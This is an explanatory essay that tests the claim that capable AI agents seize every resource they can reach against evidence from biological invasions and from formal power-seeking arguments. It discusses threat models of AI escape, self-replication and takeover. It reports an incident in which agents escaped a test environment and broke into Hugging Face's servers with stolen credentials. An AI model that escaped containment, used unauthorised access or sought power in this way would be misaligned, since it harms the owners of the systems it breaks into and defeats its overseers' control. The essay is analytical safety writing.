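# Do capable agents expand into every available niche? The evidence from biological invasions

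## What is claimed about capable agents, and what do biologists mean by an invasion?

According to a common argument in AI safety, a sufficiently capable agent will acquire whatever resources it can reach, such as computers, money and access to other people's networks. A capable agent is a system that can carry out long plans towards a goal in varied settings. Researchers made this argument long before any AI system could behave this way, so for years they had little evidence to check it against. Biologists already had a related record, because people have carried plants and animals beyond their native ranges for thousands of years, sometimes deliberately and often without noticing. Invasion biology is the study of what happened to these introduced species, including the ones that died out. Some spread across whole continents, and others stayed close to where they landed. Most introductions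 fail, according to *Invasive cane toads are unique in shape but overlap in ecological niche*, a study of the toads that people brought to Australia.

### Strong and weak forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that a capable optimiser, a system that searches for the actions that best serve its goal, expands until it holds every resource it can use. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, comes close to this in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). He describes agents that first grab internet access, might next grab energy or computing power, and in the worst case enlist trusting humans to help them escape or replicate. He expects the sequence to end with AIs replacing humans as the smartest species on the planet. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower forecast in September,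 warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet, possibly within six to twelve months, as reported in Ortutay's *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026).

The essay series *Substrate Needs Convergence* goes further than either, arguing that self-sufficient machine ecosystems would make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life over the long term. But the theory covers only systems comprehensive enough to sustain themselves, a stage most introduced species never reach.

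Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's Chief Futurist, holds a weaker version. In a post reprinted in full in *Demons in the Walls* (Welborn, 2026), he predicts that rogue AIs will replicate in the wild and try to get money and power. He thinks some may already exist, but that any that do are probably not very good at it and would not last long without human help. A model close to today's best could plausibly run on a rented cloud server, take jobs on freelancing sites and earn just enough to pay for the server. Achiam guesses that the outcome will be much less catastrophic than people now predict. He doubts that such systems would have much power, partly because they would compete for resources with AIs more aligned with human interests.

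The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* considers the milder possibility that a general AI might seek power and still settle into a stable arrangement with people, such as a mutualism, in which each side benefits from the other. Bengio's definition of a potentially rogue AI, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, does not predict expansion. He defines it as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, and then asks under what conditions one might arise.

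These writers are partly addressing different questions, because the claim combines three that need different evidence: whether an agent can expand, whether anything drives it to expand, and whether it actually occupies the niches open to it.

Ability is the easiest of these to test, since researchers can instruct a system to copy itself and watch what happens. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, divides the ability into earning money to fund operations, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles such as security measures. It concludes that models already show many of these components. Evidence about drive has to come from what systems do when nobody has asked them to spread, or from a sound argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources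 and self-preservation. A system can have the ability without the drive. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports the ability its title describes, but acknowledges that current systems may lack any persistent motivation to replicate. To measure occupation, researchers would count the copies running and record whose machines they are on and how long they have run without help.

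In the best-known incident of 2026, agents that ran on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. So they could reach resources that nobody had given them. On drive, observers disagree with the headlines about rogue AI. "Was this really running amok? No," the computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American, and Vishal Misra, a professor of computing whom Ortutay quotes, said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" behind extremely lax security. There was hardly any occupation. *On the Loose* (2026), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the agents' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, went on running on OpenAI's own computers. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) similarly distinguishes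 break-ins and breakouts, which AI systems have already carried out, from full escape, which remains hypothetical.

### The stages of an invasion

Biologists had a similar confusion to resolve. Plant ecologists mostly described an invasion as a series of barriers, while animal ecologists described it as a series of stages. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) combined the two. Its framework has four stages (transport, introduction, establishment and spread), and a species must cross barriers to get from one stage to the next. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, gives the same stages and barriers in its glossary entry *invasion stages*.

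Transport means getting past a geographic barrier. *Ten years of invasion* reports that the Altai mountains confined the harlequin ladybird until people began shipping it abroad to control pests. In the sea, most introductions happen through ballast water and the growth on ships' hulls, according to *Genomic Insights Into Early‐Stage Selective Filtering During the Transport Stage*. Organisms can die on the journey from hazards such as extreme temperatures on the surfaces of aircraft and the shortage of food inside shipping containers (Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues, 2025, *The spread of non‐native species*).

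A species that survives the trip may never escape captivity or cultivation, which Blackburn and colleagues treat as a separate barrier. Most house plants do not cross it. Many other species bypass it because people accidentally release them directly into the new environment.

Establishment is harder. The newcomers may die, survive without breeding, or breed too little to stop the population from shrinking over the long term. A species counts as established only once its population sustains itself over several generations without further arrivals. Failure depends on the species, the place, and the circumstances of the release, especially propagule pressure, which is the number of individuals released and the number of separate releases. One failure therefore does not prove that a place is unsuitable. Blackburn and colleagues cite starlings in New York and pines in the fynbos, a South African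 shrubland, as cases where a later introduction succeeded after an earlier one had failed.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply this test to software. In their simplest model, every running agent tries on its own to set up more agents. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears over the same period. The population then grows only if κq is larger than μ. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each success adds two agents, the population shrinks whenever more than a fifth of the agents disappear per round. Copied weights count as an agent only once they form an active system that can help add more agents. Crawley and Tanaka offer this as a toy model and make no precise predictions from it, but it does show that a single successful copy is weak evidence that the population will grow.

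The last stage is spread. Haubrock and colleagues distinguish it from dispersal, the movement of individuals or seeds, because spread also requires the arrivals to grow up and breed. Their formula calculates the population at a given place in the next time step by multiplying the recruits produced at each possible origin by the chance of moving from there to that place, then adding the results. If either factor is zero everywhere, nothing spreads. A species must establish itself again at each new site, and the further it travels, the less the conditions tend to resemble those where it started. The pace varies widely even within one species. House sparrows advanced between 6 and over 100 kilometres a year in Australia, compared with averages of 17 in the United States and 28 in Europe. Some populations spread and then collapse, a pattern biologists call boom and bust.

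Because a species can fail at every stage, its chance of completing them all is the product of its chances at each one. A species with an even chance at each of the four stages would complete all four one time in sixteen. This arithmetic simplifies real invasions. *Invasion strategies in round goby (Neogobius melanostomus)* reports that few field data have tested the sequence, and that establishment and spread are hard to tell apart when a long lag separates them. A species can also fail where people first release it but establish itself elsewhere.

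Some ecologists add harm to the scheme as a further stage, but Blackburn and colleagues leave it out because a species can do damage without establishing. Their example is a single fox that reached Garden Island in Western Australia. (The Hugging Face breach likewise did harm without a self-sustaining population.) Definitions of "invasive" also differ on whether harm is required. *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* notes that the Convention on Biological Diversity requires a threat to biodiversity, while other definitions require only that the species has established and spread. A figure for the share of species that become invasive is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

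Blackburn and colleagues also insist that explaining success at a given stage requires comparing the successes with the failures at that stage. This matters for the AI argument because people readily think of rats and cane toads, which passed every barrier, as examples of unstoppable expansion, and mostly forget the species that failed.

### Niches, and whether any are empty

To population ecologists, a niche is the set of conditions and resources under which a population can sustain itself. For an AI system, it would be the computers, money and access that keep it running. The standard formal definition comes from Hutchinson's *Concluding Remarks* (1957). A species can survive and reproduce only within certain limits of an environmental variable such as temperature. Adding a second variable, such as salinity, turns that range into an area, and including every relevant variable turns the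 area into a region in a space of many dimensions. Each point in the region is a state of the environment in which the species could exist indefinitely. Hutchinson called this region the fundamental niche. The realised niche is what remains of it when a competitor is present, which is the part the competitor cannot use plus any portion of the overlap that the species holds.

Two small freshwater shrimps of the British Isles illustrate the difference. *Gammarus pulex* is the common species in England, while *Gammarus deubeni* lives in the fresh waters of Ireland, Cornwall and most Scottish islands. Hutchinson thought it reasonable to suppose that both could live in ordinary fresh water, but that *pulex* displaces *deubeni* wherever they meet because it can multiply two or three times as fast. *Deubeni* tolerates more salt, so it can persist in brackish water. On this account, English streams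 are within the fundamental niche of *deubeni* but outside its realised niche. However, *deubeni* was also missing from several favourable places, on the Isle of Man and elsewhere, where *pulex* was absent too, and the biologist who had surveyed them could not explain why.

In these terms, the strong claim is that a capable agent's realised niche grows until it fills its fundamental niche. To test that, ecologists must know what was available before the agent arrived. This is difficult because Hutchinson's definition always refers to a particular species. Ecologists can ask whether an island offers suitable conditions for *deubeni*, but they can't count the island's empty niches, because there is no end to the species one might imagine living there.

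For this reason some biologists reject the phrase "empty niche" altogether. *The Origin of Niches and Species in the Bacterial World* calls it an internal contradiction, but then uses it for the gut of a newborn mammal. The gut is sterile at birth, but its anatomy already suits the microbes that will colonise it. The phrase is easier to accept in this case because the same microbes lived in earlier guts. Invasion biologists often need the idea where no such precedent exists. *A conceptual map of invasion biology* lists the hypothesis that invasion success rises with the availability of empty niches, which fluctuates over time and space.

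Karlson, Gorokhova and Elmgren (2015), in *Do deposit-feeders compete?*, tried to detect a vacant niche by measurement. For two years they compared isotope ratios, which give clues to diet, in the bodies of animals that feed on sediment. A newly arrived worm overlapped with none of the native species, and they concluded that it had probably occupied a vacant niche. However, they attributed the worm's high nitrogen isotope values mostly to the way nitrogen is recycled and processed, so part of the separation may not reflect diet. They could also identify the vacancy only after the worm had filled it. An invader does not need a vacant niche, since the cane toads in Australia overlap in niche with native frogs.

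A more workable notion is the niche opportunity, which *Potential niche expansion of the American mink invading a remote island* describes as the potential that a community offers to a particular invader. A biologist can estimate this in advance from the prey, predators and competitors on the island. The argument about AI also needs a way to estimate in advance what is available. If "available" means whatever the agent ends up holding, the claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. A testable version would specify a particular model, the hardware it needs, the cost of renting that hardware and how much the model can earn, before measuring how much of the hardware the model takes. For the most capable systems, the available niche may be narrower than "the internet", since running them may require specialised infrastructure.

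### What the comparison with invasive species can test

Several writers compared AI to invasive species in 2026, but they meant different things. In *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, published by TIME on 1 September, Perrigo (2026) took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that an AI escape could be coming and used invasive species to explain the risks. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* applied the comparison to a paper about future AI systems that could undergo Darwinian evolution. Bill Hilf, a former technology executive who chairs the board of the research institute Ai2, wrote in a GeekWire essay that AI enters workplaces one deployment at a time, such as a copilot or a scheduler, until the total is something no one chose. In his version, only people spread the software, which needs neither the ability nor the drive to copy itself.

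Achiam finds the ecological perspective interesting but suspects it may be the wrong frame. He argues that ecology describes a world in which evolution is slow compared with daily life, whereas a population of rogue AIs might rearrange itself abruptly when conditions change. This is a reason to be cautious about applying biological rates of spread to AIs. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the list of barriers applies, because a fast-changing population can still grow only if it gains members faster than it loses them.

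The invasion record can show how often a species that could live in a place ends up living there, and what stops it when it does not. It provides no evidence about an AI system's motives, because species can spread without intending to. The cane toad's range in Queensland grows because toads breed and their young move on. Whether an AI system would seek resources depends on its goals and training, and the evidence for that has to come from AI systems or from arguments about them. If suitable places stay unoccupied for long periods, that would count against the idea that whatever can expand soon will, but Soares could still be right about what AI systems would try to do.

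## Why would a capable agent keep acquiring resources?

An AI system could seek money and computers even if nobody had designed it to want them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) listed several "drives" to expect in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including a drive to acquire resources. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they do it because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with their other goals.

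### The four premises

The argument that a capable agent would keep acquiring resources needs four premises: the agent has goals about the world, more resources would help with most such goals, the agent can see this, and the next unit is always worth what the agent gives up to get it.

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, such as counting grains of sand. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, questions whether a smart machine needs desires at all, since most technology works without them, but he assumes it would have them so that he can examine the rest of the argument.

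Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risk of AI systems seizing power, sets out what "having goals" must involve. The agent has to search over plans, choose between them, act on its choice, and stick with it long enough to carry it out. The plans it considers must include some for gaining power that its makers did not intend. It also has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have time. Carlsmith thinks existing agents meet many of these conditions and that companies are building towards the rest because they want systems that can run a week-long project, though he notes that many commercially useful tasks are short.

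Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no rivals would not settle for just enough hardware to run its own mind. Extra computers would let it think faster, and it could use extra materials for backups and defences. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use resources from elsewhere to work out how to run the planet better and to protect it. He adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise these reasons to acquire more.

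The hardest premise to defend is that useful resources are worth what it takes to acquire them. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

Carlsmith, who says his earlier work was too vague about incentives, gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system for about $10 million. She has even odds of getting away with it, and if she does, she will spend her life on the run. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, wants the money under those circumstances, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught. Carlsmith thinks it is much less clear that an AI's incentives would favour seizing power than that it would be able to plan to do so.

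### When an agent would stop

Whether an agent keeps acquiring resources depends heavily on what they cost. Suppose an agent has one problem to solve, and a solution is worth $800 to it. Each server it rents costs $40 and halves the remaining chance of failure.

| Server | Chance of success with it | Value it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $400 | $40 |
| 2 | 75% | $200 | $40 |
| 3 | 87.5% | $100 | $40 |
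| 4 | 93.75% | $50 | $40 |
| 5 | 96.9% | $25 | $40 |

The agent rents four servers because a fifth would add less than it costs. If the price falls to $1, it rents nine, and at a millionth of a dollar it rents 29. When returns fall this fast, an agent acquires only a modest amount even if resources are very cheap, and it keeps going indefinitely only if they are free.

Now suppose the agent has a goal it can never fully meet, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and each server produces paperclips worth $60 to it. The hundredth server is worth as much as the first, so if servers cost $40 each, the agent never has a reason to stop buying them. Only an outside limit, such as scarcity, would stop it. If the first server costs $40 and each one after that costs $3 more than the one before, the agent stops after seven, because the eighth would cost $61.

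An agent may keep acquiring resources even if its goal has an end point. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent continues if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. *Superintelligence 12*, which summarises a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the same argument for an agent that wants ten paperclips, which always does better by becoming more certain than by stopping.

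In the server example, the agent stopped at four because it had other uses for $40. An agent that cares only about maximising the probability of success has no other use for money, so it doesn't count the rent as a cost. With a budget of $400, it rents ten servers, which leaves a 1 in 1,024 chance of failure, and then it has a reason to look for more money to rent more.

Even this agent has to avoid anything that threatens its goal. Suppose it must steal its servers, each theft carries a 1% chance of discovery, and discovery means certain failure. The sixth server adds about 1.6 percentage points to its chance of success, and the risk of discovery subtracts about one, so the agent steals it. The seventh would add only 0.8 points for the same risk, so the agent stops at six.

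Bostrom expects a superintelligence without rivals to escape these limits, because acquiring resources in space would keep getting easier as technology matures. A single self-reproducing probe and its descendants could colonise much of the observable universe. In the server example, a price that halved with every server would have the same effect. He accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents without such technology, or for agents competing with others of similar power, which might take everything before a latecomer arrives.

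Carlsmith also argues that if an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways, it would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a route that avoided whatever it minded doing. Even a slight benefit from more power could then be enough to motivate it. If the AI didn't have so many easy routes, its fear of failure and its satisfaction with what it already has would matter much more.

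An agent with a goal such as "reach 99% confidence and then stop" would stop at seven in the server example, whatever the price. But this works only if the agent really has that goal, and developers can't directly write goals into a system they train.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave "useful for most goals" a meaning that they could test mathematically. Their agent moves through a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, a choice of actions in each state and a reward for each state the agent visits. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state s as:

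POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts optimally, R(s) is the reward for starting in s, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

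Turner and colleagues work out what holds for most reward functions by taking any assignment of rewards to states, swapping the rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how often each action is optimal. Suppose one action leads to a large region of states, another leads to a small one, and the agent can't reach either region by any other action. If the large region contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the small one, then entering the large region is optimal in at least as many versions as entering the small one. Shutdown is a region with a single state, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

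The proof is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally, which trained systems don't reliably do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that later work extended the results to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn their goals.

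The optimal move does not always lead to the state with more power, so the result is not true by definition. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, going north-east is still optimal two-thirds of the time, because the more powerful state can be a detour.

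### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorems but thinks the argument for catastrophe needs much more. He argues that agents may not pursue power just because it would help with many goals, let alone pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

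To test the counting argument, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that optimal agents tend to enter it, so developers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about it. A natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. But then we can't infer much about what the agent will do from the number of states, including from the fact that shutdown has only one. This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting states, but it doesn't affect the ordinary reasons for wanting money or computers.

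Thorstad also questions whether the swapped rewards are relevant to any actual agent. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. Most ways of rearranging those values would produce an agent that avoids shutdown, but this matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had those values reversed.

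Thorstad's evidence about what training produces is weaker. He told GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can give those reasons in a chat and still behave differently in the middle of a long task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers, for example, used stolen credentials, though they could presumably have explained why that was wrong.

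In one training failure that Thorstad discusses, an agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad treats this as the mistake of a very simple system, which may be right. But the agent hoarded a resource without reasoning about its purpose, and the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't cover that case.

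Gallow criticises the thesis differently, by assuming that an agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires and asking which choices become more likely. In a one-off decision between two actions with different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. In some other decisions, it is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its own desires, or keep more choices open. For example, if it can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others, today's prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it usually waits.

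He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, or even towards staying alive. In one of his examples, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Roulette has a one in six chance of killing the agent, but if it survives, it gets the same choice again. Since roulette leads to more possible choices, an agent with random desires that commits to a whole plan in advance is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

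### A partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. He treats an agent's position as the set of lotteries available to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept some risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power might extend the set in this way, though Tarsney concedes that this requires considerable idealisation.

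Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and ranking positions by power can then fail to predict what an agent will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes prefers the first position, because it guarantees one of them, while the second gives only a 4/5 chance. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second position, because it gives a 3/5 chance of that outcome instead of 1/2. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

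The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind would consider it worse than another position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict an AI's behaviour best when it has a good chance of gaining near-total control, and to predict relatively little in a world of many powerful agents where seeking power is risky.

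Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they model goals differently. Tarsney's agent cares only about the final outcome, so two routes to the same outcome are equally good. Gallow's agent may also care about the route, and because its desires are random, it may value making paperclips after acquiring a factory very differently from making the same paperclips without one. Assigning values at random to whole histories therefore removes much of the structure that makes a factory useful. An agent with a recognisable task seems closer to Tarsney's model, although people also train AI systems to care about how they do things. Tarsney leaves open what happens when an agent is averse to seeking power.

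### Could a power-seeker leave others alone?

The essay mentioned earlier on what a power-seeking AI would do argues that it would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Most of its evidence comes from other species. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys' presence makes rodents easier to catch. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and ignore plankton. An AI that wanted rare orchids might similarly hire people to find them, which could be cheaper than building robots.

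The essay mainly argues that greater capability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as destruction, so it gives no reason to expect a worse mix of outcomes than in nature. But an agent's choice depends on which option becomes easiest, and they may not all become easier at the same rate. The examples are also mostly of species that still exist, which leaves out the ones that people have wiped out. The essay concedes that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest plants and animals.

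Mutualism also lasts only while neither side has a better option. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people because that helps. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would turn on them. The wolves presumably leave the geladas alone only while rodents are easier to catch.

An agent can coexist with others and still expand a great deal. People have kept bees while turning much of the surrounding land into farms and cities. The essay gives reasons to doubt that a power-seeker would exterminate its neighbours, but much weaker reasons to expect it to stop taking resources. Whether others lose when it gains depends on what everyone wants. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would each give way to any suggestion. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody loses. Agents that want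 different things and won't give way have to compete for at least some of that power.

### Organisms spread without a plan

A species spreads by breeding, without any of this reasoning. A cane toad does not consider whether the next pond is worth the effort of getting there. A population stops growing when deaths catch up with births, which may happen only after it has outgrown its food supply. The agent in the server example, by contrast, could work out in advance that four servers were enough.

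An AI agent does not start with the toad's tendency to multiply. Bostrom notes that an intelligent alien would probably have evolved motives to do with food, injury and offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Natural selection among AI systems could change this if copies varied and the ones that spread fastest came to outnumber the rest. Without such selection, the pressure to expand has to come from the agent's goals, its training or the people running it. An agent can also prepare for needs it expects to have later, for example by buying computers years before it uses them.

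Unused resources are harder to explain when the agent is an AI than when it is a toad. If toads are missing from a suitable pond, they may not have reached it, or something may have killed them there. An AI agent that leaves a server alone may have been unable to get it, or may already have had enough resources.

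## How many introduced species become invasive?

According to the tens rule, the best-known answer, about 10% of introduced species establish themselves and about 10% of those become invasive, so about 1% of introduced species become invasive.

Mark Williamson, a biologist at the University of York, developed the rule largely from British records and set it out in the 1990s. By 10%, he meant anything from 5% to 20% at each step, according to Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*. The paper's version of the rule starts one step earlier, with all the species that people carry to a new region. About 10% of these get into the wild, and one in a thousand becomes invasive.

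The end point also varies between versions of the rule. *Tens rule* (Jeschke and Pyšek, 2018) separates a rule about passing each stage of an invasion from one about damage. Under the damage rule, about 10% of established species and 1% of introduced species cause significant harm.

### What later counts found

Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, examined every freshwater fish, mammal and bird native to either continent to see which species people had taken across the Atlantic, which of those had established, and which of those had then spread. About half of the introduced species established and about half of those spread, so about a quarter of introduced species became invasive, compared with the 1% that the tens rule predicts. Success rates did not clearly differ between species taken to Europe and species taken to North America.

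The records run from the 15th to the 20th century. Jeschke explains in the Cary Institute's *Undesirable Expatriates* that the study covers larger vertebrates because people often moved these animals on purpose and left better records. Better records make the count more reliable, but deliberate introductions may also raise the success rate, since the people behind them usually want the animals to live.

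Few species had the chance to invade, because people had introduced only about 5% of the native vertebrates of Europe and North America from one continent to the other. *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America* (2006), a follow-up by the same researchers, covers 2,362 species. Applied to that list, the percentages would give roughly 120 species introduced, 60 established and 30 invasive. Those 30 are a quarter of the introduced species but only about 1% of the list.

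People did not choose those species at random, either. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* (Capellini, Baker and colleagues, 2015) compared 232 mammal species that people had introduced somewhere in the world with 3,458 that they had not. The introduced species tended to have larger litters and longer reproductive lives, which also helped them establish. But people do not always favour good invaders. In the transatlantic data, game species were much more likely than others to cross the ocean, and then tended to do worse at establishing and spreading.

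*Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke 2008) extended the count to the whole world and found even higher rates for mammals. Of introduced mammals, 79% established, and 63% of those became invasive. For birds, the figures were 50% and 34%. Jeschke had no worldwide data on propagule pressure, so he could not tell whether mammals are better invaders or people released more of them.

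Other tests have mostly gone against the rule too. Jeschke and colleagues collected 74 and found that 28% supported it. They counted a success rate between 5% and 20% as support and a rate above 25% as evidence against. Rates below 5% counted as undecided, so only high rates could count against the rule. Still, the scoring alone seems unlikely to explain so little support. Most of the tests (50) concerned establishment, while 17 concerned spread or becoming a pest and only seven concerned getting into the wild in the first place.

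In their later analysis of 102 tests, Jeschke and Pyšek found no support for the tens rule. On average, about 25% of plants and invertebrates and about 50% of vertebrates passed each step. They suggest replacing it with a 50% rule for vertebrates and a 25% rule for other organisms.

Jeschke worked on all of these studies except the one on mammal traits, so it helps to have a plant count by other researchers. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, built a database of 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones, using "invasive" to mean that a plant does harm. They did not measure how many introduced plants establish. Of the established plants, 17% were invasive in the average country and 25% on the average continent. Part of that difference probably arises because a plant that does harm in only one country counts as invasive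 for the whole continent but not for neighbouring countries.

In the places with the best records, the rate ranged from 7.2% on some mainlands to about a third on tropical islands. NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from a climate research centre, proposes a "twenties rule" worldwide but advises managers in regions with low rates to assume about 10%. The average in the north-eastern United States and neighbouring Canadian provinces was 11.1%.

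| Species | Source | Introduced species that establish | Established species that become invasive | Both steps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Tens rule | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Fish, mammals and birds moved between Europe and North America | Jeschke and Strayer | about 50% | about 50% | about 25% |
| Mammals worldwide | Jeschke | 79% | 63% | about 50% |
| Birds worldwide | Jeschke | 50% | 34% | 17% |
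| Plants and invertebrates, average of many tests | Jeschke and Pyšek | about 25% | about 25% | about 6% |
| Plants worldwide | Pfadenhauer and Bradley | not measured | 17% by country, 25% by continent | not measured |

### The failures nobody wrote down

All of these figures for introduced species depend on knowing how many introductions failed. In *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012) argue that many failures go unreported, and that tests of the tens rule are inadequate without them. Williamson had proposed the rule himself. They compared establishment data for birds in Hawaii and Britain with data from an earlier study, and concluded that the success rates were inflated because failures were missing and because invasive species were reported more often than harmless ones.

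Unrecorded failures can greatly inflate the apparent establishment rate. If people introduce 100 species and 20 establish, the true rate is 20%. If half of the 80 failures go unrecorded, the records show 20 successes out of 60 introductions, or 33%. If three-quarters go unrecorded, the apparent rate is 50%.

Missing records could explain the whole gap between the tens rule and the 50% establishment rate that Jeschke and Strayer found only if eight out of every nine failures went unrecorded. That seems like a lot for deer or game birds, which people shipped at some expense, though it is easier to believe for seeds in a sack of grain. So the bias probably accounts for some of the high success rate among vertebrates, but not most of it.

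Some datasets include failures. For amphibians, Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012) found records of 206 successful introductions and 165 failed ones, a success rate of 56%. *Global analysis of factors affecting the outcome of freshwater fish introductions* reports that 64% of introductions established. The rate was 40% for introductions that its statistical model rated as low-risk and 90% for those rated as high-risk. Both datasets count introductions rather than species, so a species released in ten countries appears ten times. They may also be missing some failures.

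Biological control, in which people release one species to suppress another, is a better check because the organisations responsible usually keep track of what they release. BIOCAT, a database of insects released against insect pests, listed 6,158 releases by the end of 2010. About a third led to an established population, and about a tenth controlled the pest satisfactorily. A third is well above the 10% in the tens rule, but the conditions are favourable because the organisations try to choose insects that suit the climate and know that the pest those insects feed on is already there.

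Even careful records of introductions can be wrong. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds in New Zealand, Australia and the United States* describes a release of 35 pairs of starlings in Portland, Oregon, around 1890. An early account said the birds had increased "remarkably well", and an observer reported seeing some in 1901. But a later writer dated the first record of starlings in Oregon to 1943, so the release had evidently failed. Starlings are now abundant throughout the United States because people released them elsewhere. The species would therefore be counted as a success, even though a count of individual releases would have to include Portland as a failure.

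Time lags, by contrast, make the share of species that become invasive look too low. Some species live in a new place for decades with little apparent effect before their numbers increase rapidly, according to Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*. Any count of established species therefore includes some that will become invasive but have not yet done so. Biologists call these future invasions an invasion debt, because they would happen even if people stopped introducing species today.

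The global totals have similar problems. In its 2023 assessment, IPBES counted more than 37,000 established alien species and documented harm from more than 3,500 of them, or just under 10%. That share is consistent with the damage version of the tens rule, but the total includes only species whose harm someone has studied. The plant database alone lists 2,924 invasive species. If both lists used the same standard, that would leave only about 600 harmful animals, fungi and microbes worldwide. Researchers still lack a reliable count of invasive plants, according to UMass Amherst's *Invasive Plants Species are Increasing Exponentially, But No One Knows How Many*.

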